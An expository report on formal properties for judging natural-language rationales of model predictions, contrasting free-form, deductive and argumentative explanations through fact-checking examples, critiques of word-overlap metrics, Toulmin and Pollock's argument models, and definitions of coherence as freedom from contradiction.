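# Formal Properties for Evaluating Natural-Language Rationales: Free-Form, Deductive and Argumentative Explanations

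## What a rationale is and what can be asked of it

In machine learning research, a rationale is a text in ordinary language offered as the reasons for a particular model prediction. Many researchers call it an explanation. Language models now write such texts easily, and a rationale gives someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction more to examine than the label alone. Formal evaluation judges the text by exactly defined properties, such as freedom from contradiction. Much of the work on these properties comes from automated fact-checking, in which a system reads a claim and some evidence and predicts whether the claim is true.

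Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, built an experiment around cases like the following. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model with openly available weights, receives two web documents and the claim that a windmill could turn until it falls apart without ever producing as much energy as people spent on building it. The model labels the claim False, with 31 per cent certainty, and gives a rationale in three numbered points. The first is that the claim comes from a distorted quotation, and that in the original the writer added that "a good wind site could generate it in three years or less". The second is that well-sited turbines therefore quickly generate the energy used to build them, which, according to the rationale, directly contradicts the claim. The third is that, according to the second document, making a turbine takes no more energy than the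 turbine produces over its working life.

This rationale reads well but has a gap. The claim uses the word "could", and the first half of the original quotation is that "poorly placed windmills may never" pay back their energy. Taken literally, the claim is compatible with the whole quotation, since windmills on good sites pay back their energy even if those on bad sites may not. The quotation counts against the claim only if "a windmill" means windmills in general, and the rationale depends on that reading without stating it. A reader who knows nothing about wind power can find this gap by checking whether the conclusion follows from what is stated.

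### Highlights, free text and structure

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations, most of them produced by human annotators, and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. One of their examples is a pair of sentences with the label "contradiction". In the first, a white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track; in the second, the dog runs around his yard.

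A highlight is a selection from the input, and here it might be the words "track" and "yard". Researchers want it to be compact and sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone are enough to predict the label. Some also want it to be comprehensive, with nothing relevant left outside the selection. A free-text explanation can use any words, and for the dog example it is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A structured explanation is also in natural language, but its writer must follow constraints, such as using a fixed set of connecting phrases or writing a chain of separate facts.

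Highlights fail in a whole class of cases. If the label is that an online comment contains no personal attack, the reason is an absence, and nobody can highlight an absence. Free text copes with that easily, at the price of vagueness and uneven quality. Structure restores some control. In WorldTree, a collection of explanations for elementary-school science questions, each explanation uses about six facts on average, linked wherever they share words with each other or with the question and answer. (Sharing a word is of course a much weaker tie than being a reason.)

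Older work often used "rationale" only for highlights, and Wiegreffe and Marasović report an objection that even this use credits the system with human-like intentions. This report uses the term more broadly, to include free text, structured text and chain-of-thought reasoning, which is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats chain-of-thought reasoning as a form of explanation in its own right.

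### Propositions and how they relate

To judge a rationale as reasoning, we have to divide it into units. A proposition is a single statement that can be true or false, such as "this turbine stands in Denmark", unlike the phrase "a good wind site". In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, Kotonya and Toni (2024) deliberately leave the notion open and would also admit words, phrases or tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). That is too broad for many purposes, because a lone phrase cannot contradict anything, and a phrase taken out of its sentence can support the opposite of what the sentence meant.

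This happened in a rationale that Warren and colleagues also generated, which was meant to explain the model's uncertainty about the windmill claim. Its first point cites a sentence denying that a professor said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it, and counts it as contradicting the claim. Its second point cites only the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same sentence, which leaves out the denial, and counts them as agreeing with the claim.

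Proposition A entails proposition B if B must be true whenever A is true. "The turbine recovered its energy input in two years" entails "the turbine recovered its energy input", but not the reverse. Two propositions contradict each other if they cannot both be true, like "the turbine has recovered its energy input" and "the turbine has never recovered its energy input". Pairs with neither relation are neutral.

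A natural language inference (NLI) model labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Given the two sentences about the race dog, it should return "contradiction". Developers train such models on large collections of labelled sentence pairs, such as the influential corpus introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The labels follow what a person would ordinarily infer, which is looser than the definitions above. For example, a race track is not usually in someone's yard, but it could be, so strictly speaking both sentences about the dog can be true. An NLI model's output is therefore evidence about strict entailment and contradiction, but it is sometimes misleading.

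### Four questions about the same text

With a rationale in hand, one can ask:

- Is it well formed as reasoning, that is, do its statements fit together and bear on the predicted label?
- Are its statements true?
- Does it describe what led the model to the prediction?
- Does it convince a reader, or help her with what she is trying to do?

Suppose a model is given the claim "Some wind turbines fall apart before they have generated as much energy as was used to build them." It labels the claim false and gives this rationale: "Every turbine generates that much energy within its first month. No turbine falls apart within its first month. So no turbine falls apart before it has generated that much energy."

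The reasoning is valid. If the first two sentences are true, the third must be too, and the third contradicts the claim. But the first sentence is false, because a badly placed turbine may never repay its energy, so the label is probably wrong too. Whether the text describes what the model did depends on the model. It would be inaccurate for a model that marks nearly every claim containing "fall apart" as false, since that model did not reason about months, but accurate for one that picked up the one-month figure somewhere and worked from it. An engineer would not accept the rationale, but a hurried reader may well do so, which would leave her worse off than if she had seen none.

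Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the now-standard names for two of these matters. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

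The windmill rationale has a less exotic version of the problem. It opens with a line announcing which parts of the evidence had the most impact on the predicted verdict, and that is a statement about the model. Warren and colleagues, however, got the text by prompting the model to explain its verdict, with three worked examples in the prompt, and then made sure that every rationale of this type began with that line. Nothing in the procedure measured impact. For an experiment on readers this was a sensible way to keep the texts comparable, but a reader has no means of telling from the text that the line is a convention. (Tests of faithfulness have to intervene on the model or its input.)

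An explanation can be convincing without being true, and there is experimental evidence that this happens. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A formal defect can therefore make readers more cautious, but they get no such warning when a wrong answer comes with a consistent explanation.

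The vocabulary for describing explanations is inconsistent, which obscures the question of form in particular. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh et al., 2025) lists 15 desirable properties. Its "correctness" means reflecting the AI's reasoning accurately, so it refers to faithfulness rather than truth. "Consistency" means giving identical explanations for identical inputs. "Coherence" means agreement with the user's expectations and prior knowledge, whereas in Kotonya and Toni's framework it means freedom from contradiction. None of the 15 properties explicitly requires that an explanation's statements not contradict each other or that its conclusion follow from them.

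### What word overlap measures

The easiest way to score a generated explanation is to compare it with a human-written reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the generated text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, from research on summarisation, is a family of similar counts. If a generated text of *c* words shares *m* words with a reference of *r* words, its score on ROUGE-1, the simplest form, is 2*m* / (*c* + *r*), which ranges from 0 to 1.

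Scoring explanations by the words they share with a reference can rank a false explanation above a correct one. For *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) collected 11,832 health claims with explanations by journalists and trained two models to write explanations. One claim, labelled false, was that under Obamacare Medicare covers hospital care for patients of 76 and over only if their primary care physician admits them. The journalists' explanation repeats the claim almost word for word, with "does not require that" near the beginning. If the false claim itself is submitted as the explanation, 23 of its 24 words match the 27-word reference, and it scores 0.90 (twice the shared words divided by the total, or 46/51). One model's explanation correctly denies any such rule and adds that Medicare has no upper age limit, but it scores only about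 0.39 by the same count. The other model's explanation, a confused text about deductibles and age limits, scores about 0.30.

ROUGE ranks the sensible text above the muddled one here, but it ranks the statement being refuted far above both. The averages over the whole test set are hardly more informative. On a scale of 0 to 100, the better model scored 32.3 on ROUGE-1, and copying the first three sentences of the source article scored 29.0.

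*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) compared such scores with human judgement. Participants explained three simple cause-and-effect diagrams in words, and others rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Across all diagrams, the rank correlation with rated informativeness was 0.29 for ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, and 0.13 for BLEU with four-word sequences. The best metric, BLEURT, which uses a trained language model to compare meanings, reached 0.39. For a diagram about harvests and prices, one explanation that ended in "cost then buys??" had median ratings of 2 and 1.5 but scored 0.36 on ROUGE-1. A clear explanation of the same diagram, rated 7 on both scales, scored 0.25.

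Even a perfect measure of similarity would be affected by faults in the reference explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that different annotators' explanations of the same item often overlap little, so a good explanation can score poorly just because it differs from the reference. Some references are plainly bad. In one commonsense dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys" (misspelled in the original) is the recorded explanation for 529 different items. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) cites earlier work that found invalid arguments in plausible-looking human explanations.

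Replacing the word count with an NLI model fixes part of this problem. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses one because an explanation can share the reference's keywords but mean the opposite, through a negation or a reversal of cause and effect. The score is the probability that the explanation entails the reference or that the reference entails the explanation, whichever is higher. That should catch the Medicare trick. But the score still measures agreement with a reference, and a statement so weak that any reference entails it can score high. Metrics that need no reference have a similar weakness. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) found that tautological text with no explanatory content can score as well as real explanations, or better, on metrics based on word frequency or on how predictable the text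 is to a language model. *Tell Me Why* (2024), on fact-checking in public health, acknowledges that automatic metrics generally agree poorly with people, but still reports ROUGE because nearly all related work does.

### What ratings measure, and what a formal property adds

When people give explanations an overall rating, they can rate a text that contains no reasons almost as highly as a rationale. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 participants each judged eight claims and rated how useful the explanation was to their decision, on a scale of 1 to 7. Rationales that justified the verdict averaged 5.12, and those that explained the model's uncertainty averaged 4.98. A control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty, for example that the system had judged the windmill claim false with 31 per cent certainty. These sentences gave no reasons and averaged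 4.70.

This does not show that people cannot tell reasons from restatements. No participant saw both kinds, a certainty figure is useful even without a reason, and the control group reported using the "explanation" in 34 per cent of decisions, against about 60 per cent in the other groups. But usefulness ratings evidently reflect much besides the quality of the reasoning. Finer scales do not necessarily help. Clinciu and colleagues asked separately about informativeness and clarity, and the two ratings correlated at 0.82, so raters may largely have been reporting one general impression twice.

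A formal property is a stated condition that a text either meets or violates. One such condition is that no two propositions in the rationale contradict each other. If a text violates it, a reader can point to the pair of sentences that conflict, and two people who disagree about the verdict can argue about that pair. A ROUGE score of 0.39 or a rating of 4.98 does not identify specific sentences to argue about. But this condition tests only for contradiction. The bare restatement of the windmill verdict satisfies it trivially, and the invented rationale satisfies it despite its false first sentence. It is therefore useful to define several properties, each for a different way in which reasoning can go wrong.

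Kotonya and Toni (2024) attempt to provide such a set. They say that most earlier work on properties of explanations concerned the relation between explanation and prediction, with faithfulness as the leading case. They focus instead on the form of the explanation and the new properties that can be defined as it gains structure, from a plain sequence of propositions to linked propositions to a graph of arguments for and against. Theirs is a position paper with definitions and mostly hand-made examples but no experiments, so it leaves open how often real rationales violate the conditions and whether those that meet them serve readers better.

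## Free-form, deductive and argumentative explanations defined

Kotonya and Toni describe free-form explanations as lists of propositions, deductive explanations as propositions with links between them, and argumentative explanations as networks of arguments that support or attack one another. Each definition also includes a condition that the structure must meet to explain a particular prediction. In their notation, a model *m* receives an input **X** and returns a prediction *ŷ*. In fact-checking, **X** is a claim together with evidence, and *ŷ* might be "Refuted".

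### Lists

Under Definition 1, a free-form explanation is a finite, non-empty sequence of propositions *P* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ). It explains a prediction, written *P* ⇝ [*m*(**X**) = *ŷ*], if the sequence includes some elements of the input and the prediction itself.

The example comes from the fact-checking site Snopes. The claim is that a popular Facebook post about the life and death of the mathematician Alan Turing is truthful, and the verdict is "Mostly True". The explanation consists of three propositions:

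- *p*₁: The post got most of the facts right.
- *p*₂: There is no evidence that Turing inspired the Apple logo.
- *p*₃: Turing's death in 1954 deserves a closer look than the post gave it.

Strictly, this list fails the definition because it omits the verdict, but Kotonya and Toni treat the prediction as implicit. The condition is also easy to meet. "There is a Facebook post about Turing. It is mostly true." qualifies because it contains part of the input and the verdict, even though it gives no reason for the verdict.

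In the Snopes text, the word "However" precedes *p*₂. The list drops it, so nothing shows that *p*₂ points in the opposite direction from *p*₁. Kotonya and Toni define only one property for lists, freedom from contradiction, and the Turing list has it.

### Links between propositions

By Definition 2, a deductive explanation is a pair ⟨*P*, *R*⟩, where *P* is again a finite, non-empty sequence of propositions and *R* is a binary relation over them, or a set of ordered pairs. If (*p*₁, *p*₂) is in *R*, we can draw an arrow from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The condition for explaining a prediction is the same as for lists.

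The example claim, *p*₃, is "A daffodil plant can live for more than two years", and its verdict is "Verified". Proposition *p*₁ is that daffodils belong to the narcissus genus, whose plants are perennial. Proposition *p*₂ is that a perennial plant has a minimum life span of two years. The relation *R* = {(*p*₁, *p*₂), (*p*₂, *p*₃)} gives the chain *p*₁ → *p*₂ → *p*₃.

A deductive explanation, as defined, does not have to contain a deduction. Kotonya and Toni let whoever designs the explanations choose the relation *R*, and the relations they suggest include support, relevance, having something in common, and the chronological order of the evidence. For example, if *R* is chronological order, an arrow from "Turing died in 1954" to "Apple began trading in 1976" has the structure of a deductive explanation, even though the second statement cannot be inferred from the first.

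Even the daffodil chain is not quite a deduction. Kotonya and Toni call *p*₃ the logical conclusion of the other two propositions, but "at least two years" is weaker than "more than two years". If every daffodil died on its second birthday, *p*₁ and *p*₂ could both be true and the claim would be false.

The arrow from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is odder, because daffodils being perennial is no reason to believe anything about how long perennials live. The word "perennial" connects the two statements. Kotonya and Toni say that *R* may be read here either as a chain of reasoning or as a linking of propositions by common entities, but only the second reading fits this arrow. If the arrows are to mean "is a reason for", then *p*₁ and *p*₂ should each point to *p*₃.

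That repair shows that binary relations can't distinguish linked premises from convergent ones. Argumentation theorists call premises linked when, as here, neither supports the claim without the other, and convergent when they are independent reasons for the same conclusion. In a set of pairs, both cases are just two arrows into *p*₃. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns prose into argument graphs. In these graphs, linked premises point to an empty node, which points to the conclusion. This separates the two cases, though the empty node is not really a proposition.

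Asking whether a rationale is circular or contains a statement that doesn't lead to the conclusion only makes sense if arrows link its statements.

### Arguments for and against

Explanations in the third class consist of arguments, each with a set of premises and a conclusion. In Definition 3, an argumentative explanation is a triple ⟨*A*, *R*_Sup, *R*_Att⟩, where *A* is a finite, non-empty set of arguments, and *R*_Sup and *R*_Att are binary support and attack relations over *A*. To explain a prediction, the triple must again include elements of the input and the prediction, for instance through an argument whose conclusion is *ŷ*. The arguments may be enthymemes, which leave a premise unstated, and Kotonya and Toni also permit arguments with no premises.

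Their example is the claim "The King of the United States of America lives in the White House", with the prediction "Refuted". There are three arguments:

- *a*₁: The USA has no king, as it is a republic, so the King does not live in the White House.
- *a*₂: The White House is the official residence of the President, so it cannot be that of a king or any other head of state.
- *a*₃: The title "president" typically goes to the head of a republic, so the President is the USA's head of state.

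The arguments *a*₁ and *a*₂ both have *ŷ* as their conclusion, and *a*₃ has its own conclusion, *c*₃. Kotonya and Toni offer more than one graph over these arguments. In the fuller one, *a*₃ supports *a*₂, *a*₁ and *a*₂ support each other, and no argument attacks another.

Definition 3 leaves open what makes something a support or an attack. Definition 4 supplies one answer, using contradiction and implication between the parts of two arguments, *a*ⱼ and *a*ᵢ:

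| If the conclusion of *a*ⱼ … | … a premise of *a*ᵢ | … the conclusion of *a*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| contradicts … | *a*ⱼ attacks *a*ᵢ by undercutting | *a*ⱼ attacks *a*ᵢ by rebutting |
| implies … | *a*ⱼ supports *a*ᵢ by providing reasons | *a*ⱼ supports *a*ᵢ by accrual |

The mutual support of *a*₁ and *a*₂ is accrual, since they share the conclusion *ŷ* and every proposition implies itself. Any two arguments with the same conclusion therefore form a loop, which complicates a rule against circles. Rebutting is always mutual because contradiction is symmetric, but accrual can go in only one direction. For example, "The turbine repaid its energy in two years" implies "the turbine repaid its energy", so an argument for the first statement supports an argument for the second, but not vice versa.

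The arrow from *a*₃ to *a*₂ fails the test. That the President is head of state implies neither *ŷ* nor the only stated premise of *a*₂, that the President's official residence is the White House. But *a*₂ is an enthymeme, because getting from "the President's residence" to "not the residence of any other head of state" requires assuming that the President is a head of state, which is *c*₃. If we add *c*₃ to the premises of *a*₂, the conclusion of *a*₃ implies one of those premises and the arrow is legitimate. So whether a support exists under Definition 4 can depend on which of an argument's premises the person drawing the graph has stated.

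The King graphs contain no attacks, but Kotonya and Toni give reasons for allowing them. The evidence in the input may conflict, and attacks can separate evidence for the prediction from evidence for a rival verdict. They add that explaining a low-confidence prediction may require attacks. Suppose someone adds *a*₄: "The President moved out for good last year, so the White House is no longer the President's official residence." Its conclusion contradicts the premise of *a*₂, so *a*₄ attacks *a*₂ by undercutting. A list containing both statements would be contradictory, but the graph shows that *a*₄ attacks *a*₂ and not *a*₁, and that nothing attacks *a*₄.

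### Objections to a step

"Undercutting" has an older and different meaning in philosophy. In Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the premises to the conclusion, but not the premises or the conclusion. For example, Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. We lose our reason for believing Herbert, but we have no reason to doubt that he said it, or to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

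Definition 4 does not count Simon's remark as an attack, because "Herbert is incompetent" does not contradict the premises "Herbert is an ornithologist" and "Herbert says that not all swans are white", or the conclusion. The graph would include the objection but no arrow from it, so Herbert's argument would look unopposed.

Spelling out the missing premise, as with the King, works less well here than letting an attack point at the inference. Pollock does add a premise, that ornithologists are reliable sources of information about birds, but Simon's remark does not contradict that either, because a reliable profession can have an incompetent member. The premise would have to be "Herbert is competent", and we would then need further premises that he was not joking, that we heard him correctly, and so on without a natural end. Pollock's diagrams let attacks point at inferences, and so do the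 graphs that Pirozelli and colleagues build, which place an empty node in the middle of the inference for the attack to hit. Definition 3 also permits this indirectly, since a designer may declare that Simon's argument attacks Herbert's.

The meanings of "rebuttal" and "undercut" vary across papers. In an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, someone argues, "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." They call the reply "The lawn isn't wet at all" a rebuttal, whereas Kotonya and Toni would call it undercutting. The reply that the sprinkler ran overnight is an undercut for Pirozelli and colleagues and for Pollock, but it is not an attack under Definition 4.

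### One text in several structures

A text does not determine which of the three definitions applies to it. We can read the Turing explanation as a free-form explanation, which is a list of propositions. We can also read it as a deductive explanation, with "bears on" as the relation and an arrow from each proposition to the verdict, although these arrows do not distinguish propositions that support the post from those that count against it. In an argumentative reading, *p*₁ is the premise of an argument that the post is truthful, and *p*₂ is the premise of an argument that it is not entirely truthful. The "However" then marks an attack that the text does not answer. This is appropriate for the verdict "Mostly True", but for the verdict "True" it would be a defect that only the argumentative reading would reveal.

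Kotonya and Toni hold that the output of chain-of-thought prompting amounts to a deductive explanation. This suits a trace that goes steadily from premises to conclusion, but not every trace does. Here is an invented one for the daffodil claim:

1. Daffodils die back every summer.
2. So a daffodil lives for less than a year, and the claim is false.
3. But only the parts above ground die, and the bulb survives.
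4. A bulb that survives can flower again for many years.
5. So the claim is true.

If *R* means "comes before", this is a deductive explanation, but then so is any text. If *R* means "is a reason for", there are arrows from step 1 to step 2 and from steps 3 and 4 to step 5. The relation cannot record that step 3 mainly serves to break the inference from step 1 to step 2, or that the writer has dropped step 2. Taken as a list, the trace contradicts itself, since steps 2 and 5 cannot both be true.

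Pollock's account fits the trace much better. He separates constructing an argument from accepting its conclusion, and he points out that we can withdraw the conclusion of a defeasible argument while keeping all its premises, which is impossible with a valid deduction. In the trace, step 1 is still true after step 2 is withdrawn, so the trace is an argumentative explanation. It needs an attack on an inference, which Definition 4 lacks.

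A trace that weighs two verdicts against each other is easier to handle, because its arguments for "true" and "false" rebut one another and Definition 4 covers rebutting. It is still not a chain. Cutting the first two steps from the daffodil trace would leave a deductive explanation of the final answer, but it would hide that the opposite answer came first, which matters to anyone using the trace to find out how the model reached its verdict.

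### Toulmin's roles

There are other ways to divide a rationale, the most influential of which comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin objected to the custom of setting out every argument as premises and a conclusion. Testimony, statutes and pleas in extenuation serve different purposes in a court case, and he wanted a layout for ordinary arguments that made equally fine distinctions.

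Suppose we claim that Harry is a British subject. If a challenger asks what supports this, we can offer the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda. She may then ask why the datum supports the claim. More data will not help, because she could ask the same about them. We need a warrant, which is a general statement that justifies the step from datum to claim. In this case, the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Some warrants justify only a tentative conclusion, so the claim may also need a qualifier such as "presumably".

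The remaining two roles are backing, which shows that the warrant holds (here, the nationality statutes), and rebuttal, a circumstance in which we would have to set the warrant aside, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

This explains what was wrong with the daffodil chain. "Daffodils are perennial" is a datum, and "a perennial plant has a minimum life span of two years" is the warrant for inferring the claim from it. The chain put the warrant between the datum and the claim, when it belongs beside the arrow connecting them. Toulmin concedes that data and warrants cannot always be clearly distinguished, and that the same English sentence can state a fact in one situation and justify an inference in another.

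Toulmin's notion of rebuttal is also loose. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, finds five things that a rebuttal might argue against: the datum, the claim, the warrant, the specific conditional "if Harry was born in Bermuda, he is generally a British subject", and the application of the general warrant to Harry's case. Pollock calls an objection to the application an undercutter. For example, the fact that Harry's parents were aliens gives us no reason to doubt where he was born or the general rule, but it stops us from applying the rule to him.

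*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns Toulmin's roles into a graph data structure for people who work through collections of documents with a language model. Each node has a type that restricts which nodes it can point to. Grounds (Toulmin's data) point to a claim, backing points only to a warrant, and a rebuttal can point to a claim, grounds or a warrant. In the paper's running example, the claim is that a city should add protected bike lanes, the grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries, and the warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces crash risk for cyclists. The rebuttal is that a lane should not go where it would disrupt emergency access.

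This vocabulary is much richer than "attack" and "support", but it merges some of Verheij's distinctions. A rebuttal that points to a warrant may mean that the rule is wrong or that it does not apply here. A warrant points to the claim, not to the step from the grounds to that claim, so when a claim rests on two sets of grounds, the arrows do not show which step the warrant licenses.

The most useful feature is probably that an unstated warrant gets its own node. In a medical scenario that Vink and colleagues constructed from six published papers, a researcher tests the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes. The system finds four items against the claim and sixteen in favour, of which twelve come from studies in mice. These twelve support the claim through the warrant that success in mice predicts benefit in patients, which none of the papers states. The system labels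 this warrant as inferred, so the researcher can question it directly, whereas a list of the same twenty items would omit it.

### Who chooses the structure

In Kotonya and Toni's framework, the designer chooses the format of the explanations, and the right format depends on context and on people's preferences. Before getting any explanations from a model, the designer also has to decide what counts as a proposition and what the relation between propositions is. These choices give the designer a good deal of influence over the results of an evaluation, because a designer who chooses lists, for example, will never find a circular rationale.

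GroundWork's designers fixed the types, a language model proposes nodes and arrows, and the analyst decides which proposals enter the working graph. Vink and colleagues walked four professionals through the system in sessions of about an hour each. An immunologist recognised all the node types from immunology papers. A business executive took "backing" to mean personal knowledge and "grounds" to mean a stimulus such as a conversation or a new question, readings that differ considerably from Toulmin's. A data analyst worried that handing over the structuring would mean losing control of it, since the analyst came to understand the documents by structuring them. The study had only four participants and used a guided demonstration, so it is evidence that such differences occur but does not show how common they are.

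Most rationales are written as plain prose, however, so the practical option is to extract the graph with software. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their program on 42 short arguments from a textbook, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are no longer OpenAI's newest models. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5 per cent of cases and got 80.6 per cent of the links right, counting only arguments in which at least two components matched the textbook's diagram. Its F1 score for finding the components, which penalises both missed and spurious ones, was 75.7 out of 100. Many of the mismatches arose because the program kept a sentence whole where the textbook split it in two, and either choice can be reasonable.

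On two established benchmarks with stricter scoring, the results were far worse. The F1 score for links was 0.41 out of 100 on student essays, which are much longer than the textbook arguments, and 20.8 on abstracts of medical trials, which are similar in length to them. A component counted only if its boundaries matched the human annotation exactly, and any missed component also counted against the links. When the annotated components were supplied, the scores rose to 22.9 on the essays and 51.5 on the abstracts. An earlier system, trained for the task, had reached 55.7 on the essays and 39.7 on the abstracts while finding its own components. So part of the failure comes from disagreement about where one proposition ends and the next begins, which the definitions also leave open. But the links in the essays remained poor even when the components were supplied.

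The extraction can also change what a later evaluation finds. One of the textbook arguments is that a teacher will have to pass all the students, because those who fail would drop out and the college's board does not want to lose their fees. The original argument includes no reason for the teacher to care what the board wants. The program added a premise that the teacher must follow the board's directives. That is a sensible reconstruction, but anyone who then checks whether the conclusion follows is checking the program's version, which no longer has that gap.

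The extraction step also removes circular reasoning. Pirozelli and colleagues require the graph to be acyclic because a premise may not depend on its own conclusion. While building the graph, the program does not add an arrow back to a component it has already placed, and if a cycle appears later, it merges the components involved into one. This is reasonable for reconstructing good arguments, but it means the graph can't be used to test a rationale for circularity, since a text that argues in a circle produces a graph without one. Researchers who want to detect a fault need an extraction step that can represent it.

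Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the structures their program produced varied considerably from one run to the next, and they suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent. In an evaluation, this would favour the rationale because it would select a reading with fewer defects.

Checking the extracted graph solves only some of this. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted structural defects in copies of 112 human-made graphs of short texts and had Gemini 3.7 Flash review the originals and the copies. The model found between 96 and 100 per cent of the defects of each kind, including 97 per cent of the planted cycles. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6 per cent of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. An ordinary program finds the same defects without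 error in about a millisecond. Neither check helps where the designers have left the vocabulary open. When Bąba and Chudziak had the model label each argument with a type of reasoning but gave it no fixed list, 24 of the 112 graphs had labels that were not types of reasoning, such as "undercutter_argument".

An ordinary program can confirm that each statement in a graph occurs in the source, but not that the arrows match what the writer meant. When judging the arrows, the reviewing model raised false objections more than twice as often on graphs with exception premises (13.8 per cent, against 5.6 per cent on other graphs). The researchers had used exception premises to encode undercutters in Pollock's sense, and in some of these cases the model mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

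## Coherence as freedom from contradiction

A rationale that contradicts itself cannot be entirely true, and a reader can notice the contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. Checking for contradictions requires only propositions, so it avoids much of the difficulty of extracting arrows from prose. Kotonya and Toni define coherence for lists and apply the same definition to deductive explanations. For argumentative explanations, they suggest applying it to the premises of each argument separately. The King graph passes that test even after we add *a*₄, which contradicts a premise of *a*₂, because neither argument contradicts itself.

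### From three definitions to one

In their 2020 study of public-health claims, Kotonya and Toni defined three kinds of coherence. Here, *C* is the claim, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ are the sentences of the explanation, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

- Strong global coherence: every sentence entails the claim (*e*ᵢ ⊨ *C* for every *i*).
- Weak global coherence: no sentence entails the negation of the claim (*e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*C* for every *i*).
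- Local coherence: no sentence entails the negation of another (*e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*e*ⱼ for all *i* and *j*).

Suppose the claim is "This turbine has repaid the energy used to build it", and the explanation is "It finished repaying that energy in March 2019. It finished repaying that energy in June 2021." Each sentence entails the claim, so the explanation has both strong and weak global coherence. It lacks local coherence because the two dates conflict. The explanation "The turbine stands in Denmark. It is white." has local coherence and weak global coherence but gives no reason to believe the claim.

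In 2024, Kotonya and Toni replaced the three coherence properties with a single one. Under Definition 5, a free-form explanation is coherent if no subset of its propositions is contradictory. The claim no longer appears in the definition, which now also covers contradictions among three or more propositions.

### Contradictions that no pair contains

Three sentences can be consistent two at a time but not together. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example about a train:

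1. The train arrives either at 8 or at 9.
2. It does not arrive at 8.
3. It does not arrive at 9.

If the train arrives at 9, sentences 1 and 2 are true. If it arrives at 8, sentences 1 and 3 are true. If it arrives at 10, sentences 2 and 3 are true. No arrival time makes all three true. The list therefore has local coherence but violates Definition 5.

A rationale is most likely to contain this kind of contradiction when the writer states a general rule and overlooks that a case is an exception to it: "Every turbine on this site repaid its energy within three years. Turbine 7 is on this site. After five years, turbine 7 had still not repaid its energy." Any two of these sentences can be true together, but all three cannot.

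A checker that made no mistakes could apply Definition 5 by testing the whole list of sentences once. Adding sentences to a contradictory set never makes it consistent, so if any subset is contradictory, the whole list is too. Testing each subset separately would take many more tests, since ten sentences form 45 pairs but 1,013 subsets of two or more, and twenty form 190 pairs but over a million such subsets.

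Real checkers make mistakes. Most NLI models learned from pairs of texts. Language models can take in a whole list, but their judgements may get worse as it grows, according to He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. They also prove that for any *N* of at least three, there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 statements that are consistent in pairs but not all together. The idea comes from graph colouring. Suppose we know that five turbines stand in only four countries, and a text states of every two turbines that they stand in different countries. These ten sentences cannot all be true, because two of the turbines must share a country. If we drop any one sentence, the other nine can be true, so of the 1,013 subsets of two or more sentences, only the full list is contradictory. Few rationales look like this, but checking subsets only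 up to a fixed size can miss a contradiction.

To find which sentences clash in an inconsistent list, He and colleagues look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a contradictory group that becomes consistent if we drop any one member. Their program, QXR, uses a language model to judge consistency and splits an inconsistent list in two. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues there. If neither half is, the conflict must involve sentences from both, so the program shrinks one half while holding the other fixed, and then shrinks the other. With a perfect judge, the number of queries needed to find a conflict of *k* sentences among *n* grows roughly as *k* log *n*.

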